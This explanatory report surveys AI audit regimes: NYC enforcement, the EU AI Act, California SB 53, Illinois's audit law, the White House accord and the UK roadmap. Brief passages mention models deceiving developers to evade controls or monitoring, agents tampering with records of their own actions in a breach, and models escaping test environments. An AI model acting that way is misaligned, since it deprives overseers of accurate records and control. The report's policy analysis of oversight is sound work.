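New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's audit law mainly in response to complaints. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the State Comptroller's December 2025 review of this enforcement. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

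The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of his recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that, under a new commissioner, it has more money and staff and is enforcing the law more aggressively in general. Employers may take the audit requirement more seriously than they did in 2024.

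The Comptroller's review is also a good reason to check the people who check audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It would license auditors, have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and fine auditors or withdraw their licences for serious failures. To keep any one group from controlling it, several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

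Such a body could make audits more honest, but it couldn't make companies fix what the audits find. That takes a large customer or a regulator with powers like those of the one in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by refusing to buy AI for health care or defence unless it has passed an audit at a stated level. This wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to governments.

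### Can an audit make things worse?

A weak audit may reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. When the New York law took effect, one news outlet described it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although it only required them to publish some ratios. Critics call this false reassurance "audit washing", and CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

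Defenders reply that even an AAL-1 audit provides more evidence than a company's assessment of itself, and that a report can prevent false reassurance by stating the audit's scope and what the audit could not detect. This works for a regulator or an insurer who reads the report, but less well for the pharmacy's customers, who will see at most a badge on a website. Their protection has to come from rules about who may display the badge and when it expires.

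False reassurance is most dangerous when an audit brings a legal benefit. Some proposals would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

### What can whistleblowers, incident reports and lawsuits add?

Test records don't show why the pharmacy left out questions about children, but an employee who attended the meeting would know. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protected channels for staff to reach auditors and, at AAL-4, rewards for reporting stolen models or unexplained use of computing power. A whistleblower may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, but can tell the auditor which records to ask for.

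Incident reports reveal failures that no test covered. If a child falls ill after a parent follows the assistant's advice, the pharmacy has a real case to reproduce and a reason to order a new audit. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the failure rate. Many dangerous answers do no harm because the customer ignores them, and a parent whose child falls ill may never connect the illness with the answer.

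Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to act on an auditor's warning. But liability can also discourage a company from auditing its software. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring New York's audit law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. An employer that suspects its software is biased may therefore prefer to skip the audit.

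Auditors face a similar problem because they are usually much smaller than the companies they examine. One lawsuit from a company unhappy with its result could ruin them, so they may turn down the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want this protection to be narrow, because if the law protected both the auditor and the developer, a customer harmed by a fault the audit should have caught would have nobody to sue.

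## What do current laws and agreements require?

Most of the rules on auditing advanced AI apply to the companies that train the largest models, so they may cover the pharmacy's supplier but not the pharmacy. The European Union has binding duties and a regulator that can enforce them, but it leaves outside evaluation to a voluntary code. Illinois has passed the first American law that requires leading AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the promise isn't legally binding.

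### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, though their own staff may do all the testing. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

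The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 provides for outside evaluators. A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks. A company may skip this step if the model is similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already gone through the full process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, since few organisations can examine a leading model. The company sends its results and any outside evaluator's report to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce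 systemic risks.

The Act's strongest provisions cover what can happen after a problem is found. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model, which can include its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

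In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, in some cases until August 2028. The proposal did not change the starting dates of the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules may matter more to the pharmacy, because they cover AI that legally counts as a medical device and needs outside approval. Whether the assistant is a medical device depends largely on what the pharmacy offers it for.

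### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new leading model, a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can comply by stating that none did. The law firm Cooley (2026) contrasts such laws, which depend on developers' own reports, with the independent verification that Illinois has since added.

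SB 53 also created a channel through which companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Companies have 15 days to report one. Only four kinds of event qualify, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois has closely followed California's definitions:

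- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception doesn't count.

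A company whose weights are stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft under the first heading unless someone is hurt. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would have to be reported. It caused no known injuries, so only the fourth heading seems likely to apply. Some agents tampered with records of their own actions, but a company could argue that such small, obvious experiments didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

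With a narrow definition, a state office doesn't have to sort through thousands of minor faults, but the state will hear about most near misses only if a company volunteers them. Dangerous dosing advice almost certainly falls outside the definition, however common it becomes, because it harms customers one at a time.

### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure.

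The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on its models, and avoid misleading statements about risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. If it sets them too high and keeps to them, the auditor may have to report that it complied.

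*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clients of the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the audit described in the Act's text is narrower. The duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor would consider it only as far as the company's framework covers incident response.

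In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but auditors still depend for work on the companies they audit. That conflict probably did the most damage in Gujarat, where factories also picked their own auditors. Illinois doesn't limit how many years an auditor can stay with one company or how much of its income can come from that company. Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in the safety of leading models, but they don't need a licence.

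In Illinois, auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The text does not mention weights or activations, so the first audits will probably involve some argument about what is necessary. A company can make auditors read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but without notes an auditor will find it hard to defend a disputed finding, and a second auditor will find it hard to repeat the work. Depending on how companies and auditors settle these points, an audit could resemble either of the two lower AI Assurance Levels.

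The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, describe the methods used and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the company may still make the same redactions.

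A bad audit report doesn't by itself oblige the company to change anything. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but customers can't sue under the Act. An auditor's list of deviations would be useful evidence in the Attorney General's case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit requirement covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

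Two other provisions cover things an audit might miss. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also let employees who work on these risks report concerns anonymously, and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

### Who will license the auditors?

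On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two further California laws that deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, says it creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models and systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must arrange for working groups to develop standards for them.

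The companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. CIO Dive reports that the register will come with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

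California will regulate the auditors of leading AI models, but it does not require the audits. Illinois does require them, though it does not license auditors, and companies there will have to hire their first auditors up to a year before California's register of auditors has to exist. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study how to license AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

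Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the three states' laws as the start of a system like financial auditing. The coalition campaigned for some of these laws, and they will be a foundation only if other states or Congress build on them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because national and international standards are still developing and a separate Californian system could add to a patchwork of rules. OpenAI supported both bills and also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

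### The White House accord

President Trump's administration also opposes the patchwork of state AI rules. In December 2025 he signed an order to protect AI companies from inconsistent and costly state rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). His own measures have mostly been voluntary. A June 2026 order lets the government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced systems for national security risks, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026).

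On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
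2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer sensibly specifies who must act on a finding, but all of those people belong to the company. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open whether the government should later turn its measures into law.

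The administration's defence is that the companies have taken responsibility voluntarily. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Supporters of the accord could make a better argument by pointing to its speed. External auditors should be in place three months after the signing, whereas Illinois gave companies almost 18 months. A voluntary agreement is also easier to correct than a law.

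Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her opinion article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped to design, and issues a favourable report. A developer that hired this firm would keep its promise under the accord as fully as one that hired a demanding outsider. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules, but her objection doesn't depend on that. The same weakness made audits in Gujarat unreliable, and Illinois prohibits some of these practices.

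### The deadlines of December 2026

The September text had no dates. On 3 December, the government's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX in the place of xAI, and the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that monitors model safety | 31 December 2026 |
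| An external auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A review of compliance by an independent board committee (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met the deadline even if the auditor hasn't yet examined anything. Because of the order of the deadlines, the auditor may also arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself.

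The December timetable gives the public something definite to check. By January, outsiders should be able to ask each company whom it has hired as an auditor, on what terms, and whether it will publish the results. Neither the four layers nor the timetable includes a promise to publish an auditor's report.

According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the promised controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could test this fairly directly by trying to make a model leave its test environment. The broader promise to monitor "model safety" is much less precise, so two competent auditors could interpret it very differently.

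*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord itself sets no penalty.

### Congress and a proposed standards body

Two proposals in the House of Representatives could turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal requirements. One, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would require leading AI companies to place outside evaluators inside their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The bill would require roughly what Amodei has proposed companies do voluntarily, so it would raise the same worry about the evaluators' independence.

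The other is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had circulated by June 2026. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in the same week. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company wants Congress to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which it calls "reverse federalism".

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. If a federal law's rules on audits and incident reports were at least equivalent to those in Illinois, the state could let developers comply with the federal rules instead. The White House accord wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't legally require an audit.

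Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay in July 2026. He proposed modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, supervised by a government agency, that examines American stockbroking firms and can fine or expel them. The companies were still talking in September. The accord commits its signatories only to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Elon Musk has suggested instead that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skill and little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate faults or learn secrets.

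The financial regulator for stockbrokers has influence because firms can't deal with the public without belonging to it. A new AI standards body would also need mandatory membership. If a developer could leave after failing a test, the body would have little more power than the accord. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults that evaluators find, with a clear division of responsibilities, so that evaluations don't become "a checkbox exercise".

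Congress can require a company to admit an evaluator, but the evaluator would still need a reliable way to measure dangerous behaviour. Bogen and two colleagues write in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### The British roadmap

Britain has focused on creating a supply of auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimates that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the obstacles to wider use of AI disappear. Third-party firms, which provide independent assurance, make up a relatively small part of the market.

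The roadmap does not require AI companies to be audited. It sets out plans for a group of experts to develop a voluntary code of ethics for auditors, a description of the skills they need, and guidance on what information they should be able to see. It also includes plans for an £11 million innovation fund. The experts' work could eventually supply the definition of a qualified auditor that the White House accord lacks. But the government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, and the document focuses largely on growing the assurance industry.

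### How the regimes compare

The table leaves out the proposals in Congress, whose terms may still change, and California's two laws on auditors, whose standards don't exist yet.

| Regime | Criteria | Outsiders' access | Independence | Publication | Duty to act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Legal duties; the code adds detail for signatories | Commission's experts can reach source code; evaluators under the code get what the task needs | Company picks evaluators; Commission can appoint its own | Summary, only where necessary | Commission can require fixes or recall a model; fines up to 3% of turnover |
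| California SB 53 | Company's own framework | None required | No audit required | Framework and model reports | Civil penalties for breaking the law |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Company's own framework, on ten required subjects | All "reasonably necessary" materials, under company security rules | Company picks and pays; no financial interests or fees tied to results | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No automatic duty; state can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
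| White House accord | Controls and standards that the company writes | Not defined | "Independent", with no definition | No promise | Board committee should ensure fixes; no penalty |
| UK roadmap | Plans for professional standards | Plans for guidance | Plans for a code of ethics | None required | None |
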